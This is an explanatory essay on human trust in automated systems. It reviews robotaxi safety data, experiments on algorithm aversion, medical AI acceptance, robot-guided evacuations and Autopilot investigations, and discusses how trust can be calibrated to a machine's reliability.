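There are also better reasons to care about strange failures than their strangeness. An injury count leaves out risks that happened to hurt no one. The 19 buses that Waymos passed in Austin add nothing to the count unless a Waymo hit a child, yet each pass put children at risk. The count also misses some actual harm. One rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't approved to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in a traffic lane. About two minutes later, an SUV swerved around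 it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Under the company's rules, the comparison excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo, and it excludes freeway crashes anyway.

Another reason for distrust is that the cars share their software. Human drivers make mistakes one at a time, and bad drivers are scattered among good ones. A fault in Waymo's software affects every car that runs it, which is why so many stopped at once in San Francisco. In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Shared software also makes faults easier to fix than human drivers' bad habits, since one update can correct a whole fleet.

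But an update can also introduce a new fault. Cummings suggested that an update may have caused the trouble with school buses, and Waymo declined to address this directly. Koopman would like companies to restart their safety records after every major update, since miles driven on old software are weak evidence of how safe the new software is. That makes sense in principle, but it would leave Waymo with too few miles to judge each version. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would need 14 months on unchanged software, without a single death, to show that its death rate was below the national average. It would almost certainly have changed the software again by then.

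## Why does trust fall as the stakes rise?

People are also choosy about machines that only make forecasts or give advice, so wariness of driverless cars may not be specific to cars. These machines are easier to study, because a psychologist who knows whether a person or an algorithm is more accurate can ask people to choose between them, then change what the decision is about. Many of these experiments concern algorithm aversion, which means choosing a human over a statistical method that one knows to be at least as good.

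### Aversion and appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term and reported five studies. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school and predicted how successful ten real students had been compared with their classmates. They could earn $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual rank. Before predicting, they chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or on a statistical model's. Before choosing, some made 15 practice predictions and saw how well they had done, some saw the model's results for 15 students, some did both, and the rest did neither.

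In a study by Dietvorst and colleagues, a model's predictions correlated .53 with students' actual success, compared with .16 for people's own predictions. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had watched it beat them. The effect was smaller in a task about airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

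Participants who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. Seeing only their own results lowered participants' confidence in themselves by less, from 2.70 to 2.47, and that drop could be due to chance. The model would have earned them an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so it missed the target more than four times in five. That could disappoint anyone, but they were wrong to prefer their own predictions, which would have earned $1.38.

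Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite preference. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. The measure was the weight they gave the advice:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Logg and colleagues asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true figure, and let them revise their guesses. Someone who moved from 143 pounds to 153 gave the advice a weight of 50%. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 45%, and those who thought it came from other people gave it 30%. The weights were 37% and 21% when people forecast which songs would be popular, and 38% and 26% when they predicted how attractive a stranger would find a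 possible date. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating task, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

The two sets of results are compatible. The participants in Logg and colleagues' research had never seen the algorithm make a mistake, and those in Dietvorst and colleagues' research were also more confident in the model than in themselves until they saw its results. People seem to start out willing to use an algorithm and then lose patience with its errors faster than with human ones.

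Trust also depends on whose judgement the algorithm would replace. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without the practice round, 88% of participants chose the model over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Seventy US national security professionals were more reluctant still to take advice, giving little weight to it whatever the source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts ended up less accurate than those of ordinary online participants. This is a bad sign for grave decisions, which experts usually make.

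*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, pooled 163 studies to find out when people prefer AI to humans. People preferred AI (Cohen's d = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. If either condition failed, they preferred humans (d = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) cites fraud detection as a task where people favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as tasks where they resist it.

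People avoid AI they consider less capable, but some want a human even when they think the machine is better. This preference for humans may be weaker in practice than in experiments. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), another meta-analysis, found a small average aversion (d = −0.21), and its project page, *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, reports that the effects are smaller in more realistic studies. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no aversion when people rated answers to economic questions.

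### Severity

A cancer diagnosis differs from a weather forecast in several ways. A wrong diagnosis can kill, the patient may be unusual, and the doctor may have to weigh things that nobody can measure. Any of these differences could make people want a human, and experiments that tried to vary them separately can help show which ones matter.

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 German students to imagine running a business that offered one of six services. Each student read about a single service and chose whether an algorithm or human experts should provide it, knowing that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. The students then drew one of ten cards, of which seven won €4 if they had chosen the algorithm and six if they had chosen the experts, so choosing the experts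 reduced their expected winnings by 40 cents.

| Service | How grave students thought it was (0 to 10) | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.4 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 45% |
| Choosing recipes | 7.9 | 61% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.3 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 76% |

Across the three services with the most serious consequences, 51% of students chose the algorithm, compared with 71% for the other three. Filiz and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people usually think harder about serious decisions and so should notice that the algorithm had better odds. They called the result "the tragedy of algorithm aversion", since people reject the better method where it would do the most good.

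The experiment is a limited test of severity because only 22 to 25 students considered each service, and a failure cost every student the same €4, whether the story was about a brain scan or a dinner. It does show that a grave story is enough to put people off an algorithm. But in a study by Renier and colleagues, which Filiz and colleagues cite, the size of the consequences, such as wrongly losing a loan or a job offer, made no difference to people's aversion to algorithms. The evidence that severity matters by itself is therefore mixed.

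The students' choice may also have been partly reasonable, because a success rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are. If an algorithm fails 30 times in 100 and experts fail 40 times, the experts do less harm overall when the algorithm's average failure is more than a third worse. Bad recipes are all about equally bad, but a driver's failure can be anything from a missed turning to a death. Students who worry about rare, terrible failures in real life may have done the same in a game where every failure was equal.

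### Subjective tasks and unusual patients

People may also want a human because a task seems to call for intuition. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, summarised six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. In one, they advertised advice from either a human or an algorithm and counted the clicks. For financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked on the human and 1.6% on the algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% clicked on the human and only 0.5% on the algorithm. The severity of a mistake can't easily explain this, because bad dating advice usually does less harm than bad financial advice, which can cost someone their savings.

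In another experiment, Castelo and colleagues kept the task the same and changed its description. Participants predicted a stock index's future value with an algorithm's help. Their reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 if they had read that share prices depend on objective indicators, but 0.22 if they had read that prices depend on feelings and intuition. The gap nearly disappeared (0.40 against 0.36) among people who had also read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions. So people seem to distrust algorithms with subjective tasks because they think algorithms lack the right abilities, and reading about what algorithms can do can change that belief.

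The dating advertisements seem to contradict Logg and colleagues, whose participants preferred an algorithm's advice about romantic attraction. One difference is that those participants were matching a stranger, whereas people who click on a dating advertisement presumably want a date for themselves. Research on medicine suggests that it matters whether people are choosing for themselves or for someone else.

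In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI than from an equally good human, and would pay less for it. Longoni and colleagues attributed this to "uniqueness neglect", people's worry that a machine will treat them as average and miss what is different about them. People who considered themselves more unusual resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised or was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

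The worry resembles the complaint of the student who thought a formula couldn't capture what she was like. It is reasonable for a patient with a rare condition, because a formula fitted to typical patients may well be wrong about them. But most people can't be unusual in ways that matter to a diagnosis, and patients who object to a formula for themselves but not for others are probably overestimating how unusual they are.

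Psychologists disagreed over how strong the resistance was. In three of the studies, people compared two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that people preferred the AI once they knew it had a better record than the human. When the second provider was an AI with a slightly better record, average ratings were between 4.64 and 5.25. When its record was much better, they were between 5.48 and 5.97.

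Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that people prefer a superior AI less strongly than an equally superior human, and that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. In another of their studies, participants chose among providers that differed in accuracy, price and whether they were human. Whether the provider was human affected choices most, accuracy almost as much, and price far less. However, accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, and it would presumably have mattered more over a wider range, such as 60% to 95%.

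Both sides therefore agree that people will accept a medical AI if it is better by a large enough margin. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports a survey in which accuracy mattered more than anything else about the AI, and having a clinician present made people 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, on what seems to be the same survey, adds that approval by the US medicines regulator made people more willing to accept AI.

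### Moral decisions and human review

Trust may also fall because people think machines should not make some decisions. For *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray told 242 people from the United States and Canada that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car, and half that a computer program would. On a five-point scale of how acceptable this was, the human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80.

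Bigman and Gray found the same aversion for parole, medical and military decisions, even when the machine's decision turned out well. They attribute it partly to the belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to advice reduced the aversion. Presenting it as more capable of feeling did not reduce it, and presenting it as more expert helped only when its advantage was very obvious.

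The driving study probably exaggerates the objection to driverless cars. Human drivers already make life-and-death decisions, so few people would call that unacceptable. The wording also brings to mind a car choosing whom to kill, but a robotaxi keeps its passengers alive mostly by stopping at red lights and slowing down early. Someone could object to a machine choosing whom to kill and still be happy for it to do these routine things.

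In healthcare, many people want a human to check the machine's work. In the Pew survey by Yam and colleagues, 78% of Americans were open to AI translating for a patient, but 52% wanted a human to do a final review and only 26% would let AI translate alone. For insurance claims, 46% wanted AI to have no part in the decision, and 5% would let it decide alone.

Yam and colleagues also found that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI being used in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. But 37% expected such uses to improve patients' health, so at least 7% expected better health from AI without being comfortable with it. They may have cared about something besides health, such as the relationship between patients and doctors, which only 10% of all respondents expected AI to improve.

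Human review may not make decisions more accurate, and when a machine is better than its reviewer, the reviewer tends to make the result worse. But a reviewer can explain a decision, hear an appeal and take responsibility for a mistake, so people can reasonably want human review even if the error rate stays the same.

### How much safer a car has to be

If people want a machine to be better than a human by some margin, researchers can try to measure it. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) did this for cars in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* by surveying 499 people. According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), the respondents lived in the Chinese city of Tianjin and read about traffic risks, expressed as deaths per kilometre or per head of population. They rated each risk as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable.

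Liu and colleagues asked some respondents to judge cars with human drivers and others to judge self-driving cars. For each kind of car, they fitted a curve relating the share of people who accepted a risk to the logarithm of that risk, then compared the risks that the same share of people would accept. The acceptable risk was four to five times lower for self-driving cars, which means 75–80% fewer deaths, according to Insurance Journal (2018). People would tolerate self-driving cars at that level of risk, but for broad acceptance the cars would have to be about a hundred times safer than current traffic, or roughly as safe as trains and airliners.

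Demanding a hundredfold improvement sounds less absurd for public transport than for a car. A robotaxi passenger has no more control than an airline passenger, so people may be applying the standard they already apply when somebody else is in charge.

Showing that a fleet met either standard would be very hard. By the calculation used for Waymo, a fleet would need about 1 billion miles without a death to show that it was four to five times safer, and 24 billion to show a hundredfold improvement. Driving 24 billion miles would take 120 years at Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026.

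Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes, which makes them more than five times safer by that measure. That would meet the tolerable level if people in Tianjin had been judging injuries. Most Americans remain uneasy, and they may not know the figure or may want more safety than the Tianjin respondents did. In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers called their results "not conclusive" because they came from a single survey. People also have little practice at judging whether one death per so many million kilometres is acceptable, so the exact multiples deserve less weight than the general finding that people want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers.

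In 2021 Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reported three studies of 4,566 people, many of whom would not switch to a driverless car unless it was extremely safe. The researchers attributed this to both algorithm aversion and drivers' tendency to think they are better than average. People who believe they drive more safely than most will want a car that is safer than they are, not just safer than the average driver. However, YouGov's survey suggests that overconfidence explains little of the distrust.

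Parents are stricter still on their children's behalf. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (Kothari, January 2026) describes the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a survey of more than 3,000 US consumers. About 30% of parents in areas that Waymo serves would let their children under 18 ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% elsewhere. Support for legal robotaxis was higher, at 52% of people in Waymo's areas and 34% elsewhere. Many people apparently think robotaxis should be legal but would not let their own child ride in one.

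That isn't necessarily inconsistent. A child can't judge whether to get out of a stalled car on a busy road, and the driver of an ordinary taxi could help. "Under 18" also covers toddlers and 17-year-olds alike, and the question as Kothari words it doesn't specify whether an adult would be on board. A human driver can be a danger too. Among women, 56% in Waymo's areas and 69% elsewhere were more concerned about the safety of the technology than about harassment or assault by a human driver. The rest may find a driverless car less worrying.

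### Blame when a human and a machine share control

Among other things, people want a driver they can hold responsible. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues studied blame by describing imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they would have blamed a human in the same role.

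The crash in Tempe, where both Uber's software and its backup driver failed, fits this pattern. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

In August 2025, a Miami jury considered a fatal 2019 crash in which a Tesla driver using driver assistance had reached for a dropped phone. The jury assigned 67% of the blame to the driver and 33% to Tesla, but it also ordered the company to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

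If the human usually takes most of the blame, manufacturers have less reason to fix driver assistance that lulls people into looking away. Awad and colleagues worried that the public would underreact to faults in such systems. The problem is smaller for robotaxis, which have no driver on board to blame. People may therefore be too lenient towards machines when a human shares control and very strict when none does.

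### Is it reasonable to demand more of machines?

The main argument against a stricter standard is that more people would die while waiting for cars to meet it. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and cars only slightly safer than human drivers would save some of them. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, across hundreds of possible futures. Over several decades, early release saved more lives in every combination of conditions they tried, and in some cases the difference was more than half a million lives.

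This estimate depends on the cars being 10% safer at release, which nobody could confirm from deaths alone without driving billions of miles. It also depends on the cars continuing to improve once they are on the road, people being willing to use them, and early crashes not provoking a backlash that delays better cars.

The last assumption could outweigh the rest. If cars 10% safer than human drivers took over a tenth of American driving, they would save about 400 lives a year, or 4,000 over a decade. But an early disaster might delay the arrival of cars that are 90% safer and would take over half of all driving. Those cars would save about 18,000 lives a year, so a delay of just under three months would cancel the decade's gain. If early driving instead helped engineers produce the better cars three months sooner, the gain would more than double.

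Releasing a self-driving car early can be riskier when the public demands near-perfection, even if that demand is mistaken. A company that releases a car only slightly safer than a human driver is relying on people to judge it by its average safety record, and the reaction to past crashes suggests that they are unlikely to do so.

One argument for a stricter standard is that the cars share software. Imagine 10,000 cars, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, the fleet has about one a day, and people soon learn how dangerous the cars are. If the failures all come from one shared fault, every car fails at once on about one day in 10,000, and none fails on the other days. The average is the same, but there is an 83% chance that five years will pass without a single failure. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for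 machines that share software than for the same number of independent drivers.

The risk of a fault shared by every car is a good reason to want more evidence and caution, but a weaker reason to insist that the cars be five or a hundred times safer on average. A fleet could meet that target for years and still have such a fault. It would help more to send each update to a few cars first, keep the fleet small until the software has a good safety record, and make sure that somebody can stop every car quickly. Fewer people would die with those measures than if a safer car were kept off the road until it was nearly perfect.

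People are right that someone should answer for harm. A lower crash rate doesn't settle who, but a law can. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes a company answerable for how an authorised car drives itself, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how it drives. The Act also requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is close to what passengers already expect of a taxi driver. That standard is stricter than matching the average driver, but far less strict than requiring a hundredfold improvement in safety.

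## How does trust change with experience, and what keeps it in line with reliability?

Most participants in the experiments on algorithm aversion dealt with an algorithm once, for a few minutes. Someone who uses a machine every day learns far more about it, and their trust may come to roughly match its reliability. Surveys can't show whether this happens. People who have ridden in driverless cars are more comfortable with them, but they may have been comfortable to begin with. Researchers have therefore changed a machine's reliability during an experiment and observed how the same people responded.

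### Learning to trust a pasteurisation plant

The psychologist Neville Moray ran the classic experiments with two of his students, Bonnie Muir and John Lee, the Lee of Lee and See. Participants operated a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes Lee and Moray's version, in which the plant had two pumps and a heater, and participants could run each automatically or by hand. The researchers introduced faults and asked participants to rate their trust as they worked.

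In experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. When one function of a component failed, participants also trusted its other functions less, but they still trusted separate components. This is sensible because two functions of the same component may well share a cause of failure. The more participants trusted the automation, the less they monitored it.

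Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that a fault continued to affect trust for several trials. He also found that people decided whether to take over by hand by weighing their trust in the automation against confidence in their own skill. Ratings of trust and self-confidence, together with each person's general leaning for or against automation, accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much participants used the automatic controllers.

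That is a much closer link between trust and reliance than Patton and Wickens found when they pooled correlations across people. Lee followed the same people over time and allowed for their individual leanings, which a comparison between different people can't do. His participants also had fewer reasons besides trust to choose one setting over another than someone with a bad back has to use a robot vacuum.

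Failures reduce trust much more than successes raise it, according to the studies reviewed in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. This asymmetry can be rational. Suppose a new owner doesn't know whether a machine is a good one that fails 1% of the time or a bad one that fails 20%. A success is only slightly more likely with the good machine (99% against 80%), so it multiplies the odds that the machine is good by about 1.24. A failure is 20 times as likely with the bad machine, so it divides those odds by 20. The owner would need about 14 successes to make up for one failure.

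Losing trust in a system after seeing its errors is a mistake when people hold the alternative to a lower standard. In a study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants lost confidence in a model after seeing its errors, although their own errors were larger.

### Early failures and apologies

The timing of a failure also matters. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people operate a robot whose autonomous mode became unreliable at different points in the run. The drops in reliability changed how much participants trusted the robot, and when and how often they switched modes. However, participants' trust was more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

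In a follow-up experiment, participants also reported their trust during the run. An early drop in reliability lowered trust in a way that a questionnaire at the end didn't detect. Trust also lagged behind changes in the robot's reliability. Such a lag is dangerous when a machine starts to fail after working all morning, though it is harmless when a machine is slowly improving.

A robot can regain some trust without becoming more reliable. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues had 30 people work with a four-legged robot that fetched and counted bricks. Trust fell sharply when the robot failed. The robot then displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, which restored 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. The recovery came mostly from ratings of how the robot interacted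 and communicated, and less from ratings of its competence.

In a simulated evacuation with 319 participants, a robot's apologies and promises restored trust only if it made them when it next asked people to trust it, not straight after its mistake. If the robot is just as likely to fail again, an apology that raises trust makes that trust less in line with the robot's reliability, unless people had lost too much trust after the mistake.

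### The emergency robot that got lost

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, reports probably the best-known experiment on trusting a robot too much. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies, Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the design. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them what the study was about. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.

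While the volunteer was reading with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was lit up and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer could also leave the way they had come in, which was marked with exit signs.

In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 it had just led the wrong way. Another 16 people took part in smaller tests of worse robot failures. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit.

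For six people, the robot pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reported that two of them squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood with the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again. Subtracting these six and the 26 from the totals leaves ten people, nine of whom followed the robot. Some of these people had heard an experimenter say that the robot was broken.

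Following the robot in the main experiment wasn't obviously foolish, because there was smoke in the hallway, the robot was labelled for emergencies, and it was pointing to a real exit. Finding a conference room is also a different task from locating a fire. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, but only two of the six people went in.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that Robinette and colleagues themselves offered. Participants may have realised they weren't in danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought the experiment required it. Salem and colleagues' visitors, who poured orange juice on a plant when a robot asked them to, could have had similar reasons.

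People in computer simulations were less forgiving. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) twice offered online participants a robot guide through a virtual maze. Self-reported trust fell by 53% when the robot guided them badly, and most people who had lost trust declined its help the second time. In another simulation, reported in Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, 75% of people followed a robot that had made no mistake and 60% followed one that had. When a crowd was running the other way, fewer than 12% followed the robot that had made a mistake.

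If each person in the real building had also had a 60% chance of following the erring robot, the chance that all 13 would follow it was about 1 in 770. So the setting probably matters. The early simulations ran on participants' own computers, without the smell of smoke. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports that people in virtual reality chose exits much as people in a physical building did, so a more immersive simulation may be enough to produce the higher rate of following seen in the real building.

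A later physical experiment confirms that people readily follow such robots. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm near unsuspecting participants, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. Their summary doesn't mention the robot making mistakes beforehand, so the result doesn't show that people would still follow a robot after seeing it make mistakes.

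### Watching for rare faults

Drivers have months to learn how driver assistance behaves, and this can make things worse. The British psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and step in when it fails. But experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge added that when a person has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but automation has left them out of practice.

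A better machine can therefore make the combination of human and machine less safe. Imagine a car that makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles. Its driver stays alert and catches 99.9% of the mistakes, so one gets through every 100,000 miles. An improved version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and catches 80%. One now gets through every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before, even though the car makes 100 times fewer mistakes.

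Google saw drivers relax in this way in 2013, when employees tested a system that drove on freeways under their supervision. Cameras in the cars recorded them using their phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping. The company gave up on driver assistance and concentrated on its project to build cars that need no driver, which became Waymo.

### What regulators found about Autopilot

Tesla kept selling driver assistance under the name Autopilot. In April 2024 the NHTSA finished investigating the system after reviewing 956 crashes. It set aside about half, mostly because it had too little information or Autopilot wasn't relevant. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something in front of it even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

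Investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes. In 59 of them, it was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to have played a part. It concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much it let them do, and that drivers expected more of it than it could deliver.

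These figures can't show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. They don't include the miles people drove safely with it, and Tesla's data missed many crashes that didn't set off an airbag. But they are good evidence about how people fail as supervisors, since five seconds is plenty of time for someone watching the road to react.

The name "Autopilot" may have contributed to drivers' overtrust. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports an AAA survey in which 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision. Nearly one in ten drivers thought they could buy a car that would drive while they slept. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department ruled that Tesla's use of the name was misleading, and the company stopped using it in its marketing there.

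More recent evidence suggests that supervision still matters. In 2025 AAA tested five cars with driver assistance in heavy traffic around Los Angeles. Something went wrong about every three miles, and the driver usually had to intervene. If Bainbridge was right, these frequent failures are less dangerous than they sound, because drivers who have to intervene every ten minutes are unlikely to stop paying attention.

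Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also handles city streets. In October 2025 the NHTSA began investigating 58 reports that cars using it had broken traffic laws, for example by running red lights or steering into oncoming lanes. In March 2026 the agency stepped up a separate investigation into crashes in glare, fog and dust. It was concerned that the system might not detect when its cameras couldn't see properly, and so might not warn the driver in time. A driver who had learned to trust the car in clear weather would then have no sign that conditions had changed.

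### What switching with the weather is worth

An example shows how much calibrated trust can reduce errors. Suppose a machine does a job correctly 99% of the time in dry conditions and 80% in wet ones, while a person does it correctly 95% of the time in both. One user always relies on the machine, another never does, and a third relies on it only in dry conditions. The table gives each user's errors in 1,000 jobs.

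| Share of jobs in the wet | Always relies | Never relies | Switches with the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 50 | 14 |
| 30% | 67 | 50 | 22 |
| 50% | 105 | 50 | 30 |

For example, if 300 of 1,000 jobs are done in the wet, the machine makes 7 errors in the dry jobs and 60 in the wet ones, for a total of 67. A person who relies on the machine in the dry but switches away from it in the wet makes 15 errors in the wet jobs, which brings the total down to 22.

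Always relying on the machine is better than never relying on it if less than about 21% of the jobs are in the wet. If some jobs are wet and some are dry, relying on it only in the dry is better than either. In the first row, the machine is right 97.1% of the time on average. Someone who knows only that figure will sensibly prefer the machine to a person, but will make twice as many errors as someone who checks the weather and switches. Lee and See called this matching of trust to conditions "specificity".

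Switching can work without perfect judgement. If the user mistakes a wet job for a dry one a fifth of the time, the total in the second row rises only from 22 to 31. Losing one's own skill raises the total more. If the user gets out of practice and is right only 85% of the time in the wet, the total rises to 52, slightly more than for someone who never uses the machine and stays in practice.

People may also take a while to learn that the machine is bad in the wet, because it has a 33% chance of getting its first five wet jobs right. Someone who has seen it succeed hundreds of times in the dry could easily conclude from those five that rain makes no difference. The driver who crossed in front of a haul truck at a mine may have made a similar assumption.

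### Showing confidence and stating limits

One remedy is for the machine to show how likely it is to cope. In 2013 Tove Helldin and colleagues tested this with 59 people in a simulated drive through snow. Those who saw a display of the car's estimated ability to drive itself trusted the car less than the others did and took over faster when they needed to. They also spent more time looking away from the road, presumably because they could rely on the display. Looking away is efficient if the display is accurate, but it leaves the driver worse off if the display overstates the car's ability.

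In a 2006 simulator experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, pilots flew with a system that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Those who could see a continuously updated confidence level for the system stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability.

But showing people a machine's confidence doesn't always improve their decisions. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. People who saw the AI's confidence followed it more when it was more likely to be right, but their decisions weren't more accurate overall. People can improve on a machine's doubtful answers only if they have knowledge it lacks. In the weather example, switching works because the person is better than the machine in wet weather.

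Another approach is to explain the machine's limits before people use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in Britain. Each participant saw an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions and rated how far they trusted each assessment. The AI gave scores for how likely melanoma was and how reliable its prediction was. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, and three others saw confident predictions, doubtful ones or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same lesion could change the AI's answer.

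Learning about the AI's limits had a small and inconsistent effect. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings of trust and estimated accuracy with six measures of the AI's actual performance. The groups that knew most and least about the limits differed significantly on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. Learning about the limits made no reliable difference to general trust in the system once the researchers adjusted for people's prior attitudes. It also didn't matter whether the examples were confident or doubtful.

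Ventura and colleagues concluded that the cases people saw mattered more than the instructions. The 15 cases came in five sets, and the choice of set explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust was calibrated, while the instructions added about 3%. But the study measured calibration as the gap between a person's rating and the AI's performance on that person's set, so two people who gave identical ratings would get different scores if the AI had done better on one of their sets. The difference was much smaller for the ratings themselves, where the sets explained only about 6% of the variation and the instructions added 5%.

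Participants' calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, but they never found out which of the AI's predictions were right. The result is probably more relevant to medical advice than to driving, because a driver usually learns whether the car stopped, while someone who uses an app to check a mole may not learn whether the app was right for months, if ever.

### Explanations and small adjustments

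Explanations can make people rely on a machine more without making their trust more accurate. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated office in which a robot took a roundabout route before an emergency. During the emergency, the robot pointed one way while a crowd ran the other.

| What the robot told people | Share who followed it |
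|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% |
| An invitation to follow, with no reason | 22% |
| That it was a robot | 25% |
| That it was an emergency robot | 32% |
| That it knew the closest exit | 44% |

The increases from 12% to 22% and 25% could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that an empty reason persuades people. The increase to 44% was clear, but the two exits were equally far away, so the most persuasive explanation gave people no good reason to prefer the robot's exit. Nayyar and colleagues warned that explanations could lead people to trust robots too much. A longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and delayed them by more than seven seconds.

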